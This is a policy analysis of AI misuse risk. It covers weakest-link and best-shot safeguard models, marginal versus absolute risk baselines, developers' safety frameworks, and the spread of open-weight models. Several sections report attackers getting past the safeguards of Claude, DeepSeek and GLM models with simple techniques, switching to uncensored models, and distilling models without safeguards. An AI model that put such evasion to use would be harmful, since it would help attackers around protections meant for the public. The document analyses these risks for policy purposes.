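If all models are equally capable, the least safeguarded one sets the risk, because attackers go to whichever model blocks the least. Safeguards then work like a sea wall, which protects only as well as its lowest stretch. From the attackers' side, this is the best-shot rule, since they need only the most helpful model. When capabilities differ, the greatest risk comes from the model with the largest product of capability and the help its safeguards let through.

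The rule affects how much people contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding (benefiting without contributing) would be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. Their experiments strongly confirmed this. Under the weakest-link rule, a neighbour who neglects their part of the sea wall floods their own house along with everyone else's, so each has a reason to maintain it.

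A developer that doubts its model is dangerous, or that profits from releasing the weights, may have little interest in safeguards, and its weak ones then set the level of protection for everyone. Other developers gain nothing from stronger safeguards, which is roughly why some AI companies reserve the right to relax theirs if a competitor's are weaker.

### Three conditions for adding no risk

Suppose a competitor has already released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and a company with an equally capable model weakens its own safeguards to match. On the attacker's-choice model, the risk of misuse stays the same. Williams and colleagues list three conditions this claim depends on, and don't consider the list exhaustive. They think the first two are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold.

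The first condition is that attackers know about the competitor's model and what it can do. Suppose that in the earlier example only 30% of attackers know about the open-weight model, and the rest use the frontier model because it is famous. The average attacker gets 0.3 × 54 + 0.7 × 5, or 19.7 units of help. If the frontier company loosens its safeguards to let through 50%, the average rises to 51.2, although the most help available from either model is still 54.

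Extra models can also raise the risk when not every attacker knows about each one. Suppose a second open-weight model appears, identical to the first, and each attacker has a separate 30% chance of knowing about it. Then 51% of attackers know about at least one of the two, and the average rises from 19.7 to 30. With ten such models, 97% know about at least one, and the average reaches 52.6. This is the same formula for independent chances as before, applied to attackers who might discover a model instead of developers who might fail. It probably overstates the effect, since people who know about one open-weight model tend to know about others.

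The second condition concerns switching costs, which Williams and colleagues think are probably low in most cases. But an attacker may lack the computing power or skill to run an open-weight model. If that difficulty cancels out 10 of the 54 units, the open-weight model is worth only 44 to the attacker. A frontier model that lets through 50% is then the better choice and raises the total from 44 to 50.

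The third condition is that using two risky models together gives attackers no extra benefit. Suppose an attack has two parts and is only as effective as the weaker one. One model offers 50 units of help with the first part and 20 with the second, while another offers 20 and 50. An attacker with either model alone is limited to 20 units on one part, but an attacker with both can get 50 on each. Williams and colleagues think this condition is the least likely to hold, because models often have different strengths.

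These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. But if any of the conditions fails, a company that weakens its safeguards can add to the risk even when a competitor's safeguards are already weak.

### Which models attackers use

Records of real attacks, almost all of them from hacking, offer a partial test. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers were combining automated hacking software, originally designed for security testing, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software use a model that runs on its developer's computers, so a reseller can supply a well-known commercial model to people the developer never approved.

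These attackers didn't need the best model available. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. An older model may be good enough for that kind of work, in which case attackers would choose a model based on its cost and safeguards.

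Most attackers also have to choose from AI systems that others have built, as the model assumes. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* describes an earlier NCSC forecast that, until 2027, only highly capable states would have the resources to build their own AI models for hacking.

There are several documented cases of attackers using open-weight models:

- Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, said in November that older models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had worked well enough for many attackers, and that their safeguards were easy to overcome.
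- Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI.
- Fancy Bear, a group linked to Russia, used malicious software that relied on an open-weight Qwen model to write commands for exploring a victim's system, according to TechBriefly (2026).

Weak safeguards may not explain all of these choices. A Chinese state group might prefer a Chinese model anyway, and any group might prefer a model that runs on its own machines, where no company can monitor how the model is used.

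Loui also emphasised the harness, the software around the model that manages its memory and tools and guides its actions. A better harness can make an old model more capable without retraining. If a better harness raised the open-weight model's capability from 60 to 80, the model's usable help would rise from 54 to 72. In Argentina, someone attacking a healthcare organisation gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next year.

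But attackers also use well-guarded models. CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups that were active between May and August 2026, one of which compromised at least 15 organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article, the groups mostly used versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with DeepSeek models. All four got around the safeguards. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) at Anthropic analysed 832 accounts linked to malicious activity. Google found that Xanthorox, a service that criminals advertised as an independent AI model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards had been bypassed.

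The simplest explanation is that these safeguards let through much more than 5% of the help that hackers want. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports on prompt logs that Cisco's security researchers collected from attackers' computers. Most of the attackers needed no sophisticated technique to persuade the models to comply, whichever model or platform they used. Hacking is hard to safeguard against because security testers legitimately ask for much of the same help.

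If the frontier model in the example let through 60% of the help with hacking, it would be the attacker's best choice, and tightening its safeguards would reduce the risk. But attackers would switch to the open-weight model once the frontier model provided less than 54 units of help, so even perfect safeguards would reduce the total only from 60 to 54. Biasini describes one attacker who, when a model refused a task, switched to an uncensored version that completed it. Attackers may also choose models out of habit, since the logs came from popular programming tools such as Claude Code and Cursor.

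Nobody seems to have published a reliable breakdown of attacks by model, and the available reports conflict. In June, Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini*, reported that hackers were boycotting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in large numbers. Four months later, CrowdStrike reported that the four groups it covered were using mostly Claude.

Both sources of data are incomplete. Anthropic can count malicious accounts on its own service, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so company data probably undercount attacks that use them. CrowdStrike avoided that problem by examining the attackers' own servers, where it found evidence of both hosted and open-weight models. It could do this only because the groups had left those servers open to anyone on the internet, and more careful groups may choose different models.

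Firms that monitor criminal forums describe much the same sources as the NCSC. KELA's *AI Threat Landscape Report* (2026) warns about low-skilled attackers using weakly safeguarded open models and an underground trade in access to AI services. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted more than 22 million illicit posts about using AI for crime in the first half of 2026. This count measures talk and advertising rather than attacks, and both firms sell protection against the threats they describe.

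### Whether biological misuse follows the same pattern

There is no comparable record for biological weapons. Williams and colleagues' main example of misuse is a terrorist who wants to build one, but their account of how the terrorist might choose a model is an argument without evidence from real cases.

The main reason to expect a difference is that designing a new pathogen may require a minimum level of capability, as in the earlier example. If the minimum is 80, the open-weight model, at 60, gives no usable help, however little its safeguards block. Attackers can then use only the frontier model, which offers 5 units. Tightening its safeguards to let through 1% instead of 5% would reduce the danger by four-fifths, whereas the same change made no difference when the open-weight model was capable enough.

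This protection lasts only until a weakly guarded model reaches the required level. An open-weight model with a capability of 80 that lets through 90% of it would give attackers 72 units, and the frontier company's safeguards would no longer limit the total. The required level depends on the weapon. Producing a known pathogen probably takes less capability than designing a new one, so attackers might already have a choice of models for the first task but not the second.

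Safeguards may also matter more in a long project. Suppose an attacker needs ten separate pieces of help, and each request has an independent chance of getting past the safeguards. If a model lets through 90% of such requests, the chance of getting all ten is about 35%. If it lets through 60%, the chance is about 0.6%. Multiplying capability by the share let through would therefore greatly understate the difference between two equally capable models. However, assuming independence makes the safeguards look more effective than they are, because someone who has obtained one forbidden answer can probably obtain others.

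Not knowing about other models, and the effort of switching to them, could be greater obstacles in biology than in hacking. Hackers are used to installing unfamiliar software and comparing tools, while someone with a grudge and some laboratory training may just use the most famous chatbot. Williams and colleagues note that such a person might choose a well-known model over a more capable but obscure one, in which case weaker safeguards on the former would make an attack more likely to succeed. A group that spends months planning an attack, however, has time to find the most helpful model.

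The same caution applies to the largest cyberattacks. Most of the evidence on hackers' choices comes from attacks that exploited familiar weaknesses. Attackers who use older open-weight models today might need a frontier model's capabilities to take down several essential systems at once.

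## How the choice of baseline can hide a rising total

A company that relaxes its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker is measuring marginal risk, with the competitor's model as the baseline. Every company can pass this comparison while the total risk rises, because each model that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next.

### Ten increases of 10%

In the earlier example, the chance of a catastrophic attack over ten years was 10 in 1,000 without modern AI. Suppose that a regulator approves any model that raises the current risk by no more than 10%, and that companies release ten models that each raise it by exactly that much. If R_0 is the risk at the start, the risk after n releases is

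R_n = R_0 × 1.1^n

Suppose the risk starts at 10 in 1,000 and each release raises it by 10%. The first release takes it to 11 in 1,000, the second to 12.1 and the tenth to 25.9, about 2.6 times the starting level. The tenth release adds 2.4 in 1,000, more than twice as much as the first, but it passes the same test if the test compares each release only with the one before.

Now suppose the regulator compares every model with the world before modern AI, and lets the total risk rise by at most 5 in 1,000. The regulator allows the first four releases, which take the risk to 14.6 in 1,000, but refuses the fifth, which would take it to 16.1. The Eagle Terrace assessment used this kind of baseline when it counted the 38% of songbird habitat that earlier developments had removed. An assessor who started from the remaining habitat would have missed that loss.

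Total risk rises only if each release adds some, and a near copy of an existing model might not add any. But companies compete by making their models more capable, so a series of small increases seems more likely than no increase.

### Baselines with and without AI

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied. They warn that with post-AI baselines, each model may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare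 to reduce the combined risk by the time it is unacceptably high.

The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual rise "risk creep" and describes a similar choice between static and marginal baselines. A static baseline is fixed at one date, such as 2023, which makes results consistent and easy to compare. But it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and the Forum doubts that companies could keep to it without industry-wide or international standards. Risk can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If cheaper laboratory equipment raised the risk from 10 to 13 in 1,000, a company with a fixed limit of 15 could add less risk than before without exceeding it.

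As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers match the strictness of the current ecosystem and share enough information for others to do the same. That would prevent a company from falling behind the rest, but the standard would still drop if the other companies loosened theirs together.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had AI help with a baseline without AI. Among 153 novices working in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but much more capable ones have appeared since.

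A trial of the same size would be a poor way to compare each new model with the last. Suppose half the novices succeed with the old model, and the researchers split the participants evenly between the old model and the new one. The trial would usually miss the improvement if the new model's success rate were below about 65%. Four successive models could each raise the success rate by a tenth of its previous value, taking it from 50% to 73%, and four separate trials would probably find no significant difference each time. A single trial comparing the fourth model with the original would probably detect the change.

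### What the companies' policies allow

Williams and colleagues report that at least six of the thirteen developers with safety frameworks in October 2025 took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

| Policy | Role of other companies' models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
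| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Google DeepMind may adjust security if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | The assessment counts what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
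| Amazon, February 2025 | The assessment counts what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the other system exists and lacks comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

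Google DeepMind's policy had no such provision in 2024. In the February 2025 version, the company said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In September it dropped that line but still described its security recommendations as effective only if the whole field applied them.

Suppose two equally capable models could each make an attack possible. If Meta applies its test literally, neither model is critical, because the attack would still be possible with the other. Yet together the two models create the whole danger. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

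### Anthropic's change of starting point

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The company broadened the clause in October 2024. By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic could lower its safeguards on the grounds that doing so would add little to the risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

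Version 3.0, in February 2026, went further. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and lower them only if competitors' were weaker. It now starts from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable and made protection against theft by the most capable states a recommendation for the whole industry.

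Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding.

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

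The policy includes two commitments to delay development if necessary. One applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other applies if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In both cases, Anthropic would lose relatively little by being cautious. Anthropic makes no such commitment for a close race with a careless rival, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

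Anthropic has added some checks on its use of marginal risk. If it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high but goes ahead partly because its own addition is small, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how that comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision.

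### Two figures that both miss the actual total

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gives both kinds of assessment, but uses "absolute" in an unusual sense. It defines marginal risk as what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk as what the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

Suppose one careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of a model, and four less careful developers each have a separate 3 in 1,000 chance. The careful developer's marginal risk is about 1 in 1,000. Anthropic's definition of absolute risk treats all five developers as equally careful, so it gives a total of about 5 in 1,000, while the actual total is about 13 in 1,000.

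The February report rated every risk it covered as low or very low. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (AI systems acting against people's intentions) from "very low" to "low" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the change reflects greater uncertainty, since Anthropic's argument supported "very low".

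Anthropic also acknowledges that its work may help other developers build powerful models sooner, for instance by attracting investment to the industry. If a competitor's model exists partly because of Anthropic's, including the competitor's model in the baseline understates Anthropic's contribution to the risk.

Even a company that reports absolute risk has to choose baselines for its thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research. To meet it, the pace of progress must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Suppose the fastest earlier pace was 10 points a year, the pace without AI would now be 4, and the actual pace is 9. AI has more than doubled the pace, but the threshold is not met because that would take 20 points a year. Anthropic reasons that progress in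 such a case would probably continue at a steady rate. Requiring both comparisons makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it means AI could make a very large contribution without meeting the threshold.

Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026 and its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks they should need much stronger reasons than that.

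### The case for looking at competitors

The companies make a serious argument that strict safeguards may take time and money without making anyone appreciably safer if attackers can already use an equally capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable.

Leaving the market could even make matters worse. Suppose a careful company and a careless one each have 10 million users. The careful company's model causes one serious accident a year per million users and the careless company's causes five, for a total of 60. If the careful company withdraws its model and all its users switch, the total rises to 100. The total also rises to 100 if the careful company stays but lowers its safeguards to match its rival's. The argument therefore supports staying in the market much more strongly than it supports weakening safeguards.

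Williams and Freund of GovAI also think the collective action problem is real. They were at first rather negative about Anthropic's rewrite, but came to think it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning that might have prompted governments to act. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it.

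In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers do. The pause shows that a leading company can pause releases without waiting for its rivals, but it is a limited test of the collective action argument because a company that stops releasing models can still develop them.

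### A sudden slide or a slow creep

A company that cites its competitors' weak safeguards to justify relaxing its own must first establish that those safeguards are weak. Williams and colleagues note that developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Outsiders have even more difficulty judging a company's safeguards. Constantin reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, which a competitor could hardly have known before Anthropic disclosed it. The company must then show that relaxing its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. For misuse, that depends on the three conditions about what attackers know, how easily they can switch models and whether they use several.

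Williams and colleagues argue that safety standards could erode even if companies made these judgements perfectly. In a race to the bottom, one careless developer sets a new baseline and the others quickly follow. Suppose five companies have equally capable models whose safeguards let through 5% of dangerous help, and a sixth releases one that lets through 50%. If attackers choose the most helpful model, the other five can loosen their safeguards to 49% without increasing the help attackers can get. But if the sixth company then repairs its model, attackers can still get 49% from any of the others. No company can reduce the risk much by acting alone, although all six together could bring it back to 5%.

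The other pattern is slower. Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog failing to notice the water heating up. Each company makes an easily defended decision that adds a little risk, and nobody is responsible for watching the total. The ten increases of 10% follow this pattern.

Other industries use comparisons that don't allow such a rise. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. It permits no increase in risk, so there is nothing to compound. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. A rule of no increase would still depend on good measurement, since a company that mistook a 10% increase for zero would pass.

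The earlier example of the five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is fatal, shows how badly marginal reasoning can fail once everyone has stopped taking precautions. If none of the mines offers protection, the first three to introduce it save nobody, because the worker is still exposed at two others. The fourth saves the worker's life, but an owner who looked only at marginal risk would see no reason to be among the first three.

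Some courts deal with this by dropping the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims when several models contribute to the same harm, though they have not done a full legal analysis. A company that recognised a risk, protected against it, and then weakened that protection because of a competitor would also find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

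## When dangerous capability spreads and cannot be recalled

A company that has relaxed its safeguards to match a competitor's can tighten them again if its model runs only on its own computers. Once the model's weights (its trained parameters) are public, tighter safeguards can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Dangerous capability may therefore build up like a persistent pollutant, which stays in lake mud long after the factory that discharged it has closed.

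### Stocks and flows

A flow is the amount that enters the lake in a given period, and a stock is the amount already there. Suppose a factory discharges 10 kilograms of a long-lived chemical each year, and 5% of the stock in the sediment breaks down or washes away each year. If E is the yearly discharge and d is the share lost, the stock after t years is

S_t = (1 − d) × S_(t−1) + E

The stock rises towards E/d, or 200 kilograms, at which point the lake loses as much of the chemical each year as it receives. If the factory then closes, about half of the chemical remains after 13 years. If d were zero, the stock would never level off, and closing the factory would only stop it from growing.

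For public weights, d is close to zero. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on unmonitored private systems. A model that stays on its developer's computers is more like a flow, because the developer can close accounts, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer still can't take back what users have already learned.

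### How access affects the total

Suppose each person with access to a dangerous model has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to cause a catastrophe in a given year. If N people act independently, the earlier formula for separate chances gives a yearly risk of

P = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

| People with access | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
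| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The total risk also depends on how long people keep their access. Suppose 10,000 new people gain it every year for ten years. If they all keep it, they accumulate 550,000 person-years of access, and the chance of a catastrophe within the decade is 42%. If a developer could cut off each group after a year, they would accumulate 100,000 person-years, and the chance would be 9.5%.

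Nobody has measured the average chance that a person will carry out a successful attack in a given year, and an average would hide large differences between people. It could be one in a million because ten people out of 100,000 would attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of success, while the rest would never try. A developer that kept those ten from using its model could serve everyone else without adding to the risk, but it can't keep anyone out once the model's weights are public.

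### How capability reaches more people

Dangerous capability spreads beyond recall most directly when a developer publishes a model's weights. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, to the defenders in Project Glasswing. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with similar skills, and later published its weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model has 320 billion parameters and a permissive MIT licence. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 320 gigabytes, which is too much for an ordinary laptop but not for a rented server.

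Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but government testers at AISI also met little resistance from the safeguards of two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Theft of a model's weights may at first give access to only one group, which has good reason not to share them. The number of people with access barely changes, but the thieves may be far more dangerous than the average user. If they sell or publish the weights, the theft would have the same effect as an open release. Something similar happened in early 2023, when Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers and somebody soon posted the weights online.

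A developer can also train its model on another model's outputs, a technique called distillation. This doesn't require the other model's weights, so protecting them doesn't prevent it. Distillation may give a rival's model some of the original model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the rival then releases that model's weights, anyone can get those abilities too.

As costs fall, more people can use capabilities that are already available, and each person can try more often. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $1,000 would buy 11 attempts with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with the DeepSeek model, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far in each attempt. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned published security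 fixes for a web browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

If open-weight models keep catching up, a company that restricts a dangerous capability only delays its spread. Several groups have estimated how long that delay lasts.

The research group Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the days since. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the data and treated the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. A stricter version required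 the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and looked up when a public closed model first matched each open one. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) bases its estimate on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, so developers could not have trained their models on those questions. For hacking, AISI compared models on short tasks and simulated networks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index.

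| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Raschka | General capability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
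| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Part of the spread comes from timing. The best open model in Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

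The larger gap on private tests suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open models. Epoch AI says its four-month figure may be too low for the same reason, and adds that companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. AISI's results have a smaller bias in the other direction, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

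The trend is unclear too. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's average gap in general capability grew from three months (for January 2023 to October 2025) to four. Three to seven months seems a reasonable range for most purposes, with eight to ten possible for abilities that public tests measure badly.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of what the open models can do. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared several models on a simulated attack on a company network. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It still finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this result doesn't show that Kimi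 K3 could break into a well-protected company.

Defenders can use the lag to prepare. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, though fixing them takes longer than finding them. If protecting a system takes nine months, a seven-month lag leaves attackers two months to exploit it, and a four-month lag leaves them five.

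Delay also has some value by itself. In the earlier example, keeping a model from 100,000 people for six months avoids a 4.9% chance of catastrophe. After that, the yearly risk is as high as it would have been without the delay, unless defenders have used the time to reduce it.

### The unilateralist's curse

How long a capability stays restricted depends on the developer most willing to release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed this kind of problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

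The unilateralist's curse can arise even when every developer wants the best outcome for the world. Suppose that releasing a model would do one unit of net harm. Each of ten developers estimates the net value of release with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of one unit, and releases the model if the estimate is above zero. Each developer has a 16% chance of releasing it, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82%. If release required six of the developers to agree, the chance would be 0.2%.

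Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others think, for example by discussing the decision or following the majority. A developer acting alone could also require a higher estimated benefit before releasing a model. If each of the ten released the model only when its estimate was above one unit, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 82% to 21%. This rule would rarely block a release worth one unit of benefit, because at least one developer would still go ahead 99.9% of the time.

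GLM-5.3 shows how one developer's decision can limit the effect of another's caution. Its developer, Z.ai, delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But once the weights were public, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview could no longer keep similar skills from attackers.

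This case fits the curse only partly, because the two companies differ in their commercial interests as well as their estimates of the danger, so better information might not bring them to agree. Developers also read much of the same evidence, so their errors are probably correlated. If all ten made exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 16%. Following the majority is also a problem when most leading companies sell access to closed models, because they would profit from a rule against open ones.

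### The case for open release

The curse applies only to releases that do more harm than good, and open models have substantial benefits. AISI lists several, including that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own task and rely on it not to change. AISI's transparency researchers need access to weights for some of their work. Mozilla's examples include speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and an app that diagnoses disease in cassava plants for East African farmers without a phone signal.

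Openness may also reduce the risk of concentrated power, which a regulator who counted only misuse would miss. According to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. If only a few companies controlled the most capable AI, they might gain the kind of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

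Open models can help with security too. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not just to partners selected by a closed company. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders have the advantage because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. He adds that AI gives skilled attackers less new capability because they could already break into almost any organisation.

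Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends largely on how quickly defenders act. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Lee's browser result supports Papadatos, since even when a fix comes quickly, attackers have time to learn from it.

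The record of actual harm is hard to interpret. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights were released, no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran privately.

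A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed later that month. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) says that the cyber risks of AI have started to materialise, but that the strain on emergency responders might be a sign of the system working. The disclosures don't settle the matter either, because they concern flaws rather than attacks, and defenders may have found many of them.

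### Older models and second releases

A public model stays available, but it may become less dangerous as defences improve. If 100,000 people have access and each person's chance of causing a catastrophe stays at one in a million a year, the risk of a catastrophe within ten years is 63%. If better defences halve that chance every year, the ten-year risk is about 18%, and nearly all of it falls in the first few years.

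The idea that an old model becomes less dangerous over time is most plausible for hacking, because the flaws it exploits best disappear as people install fixes. Defences against a pathogen improve more slowly, because people need time to develop vaccines, build stockpiles and screen orders for dangerous DNA. Old models can also become more capable, for instance when someone gives them better software tools.

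A second release of the same capability usually adds less risk than the first. Suppose one model gives 100,000 people access to a dangerous skill, and an equally capable model then attracts 100,000 users, 90,000 of whom already had access to the first. The yearly risk rises from 9.5% to 10.4%, less than a tenth of what the first model added. But if the second model were small enough to run on a laptop and raised the total number of people with access to 500,000, the yearly risk would be 39%, even though the model had no new capabilities.

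### Where the comparison with sediment fails

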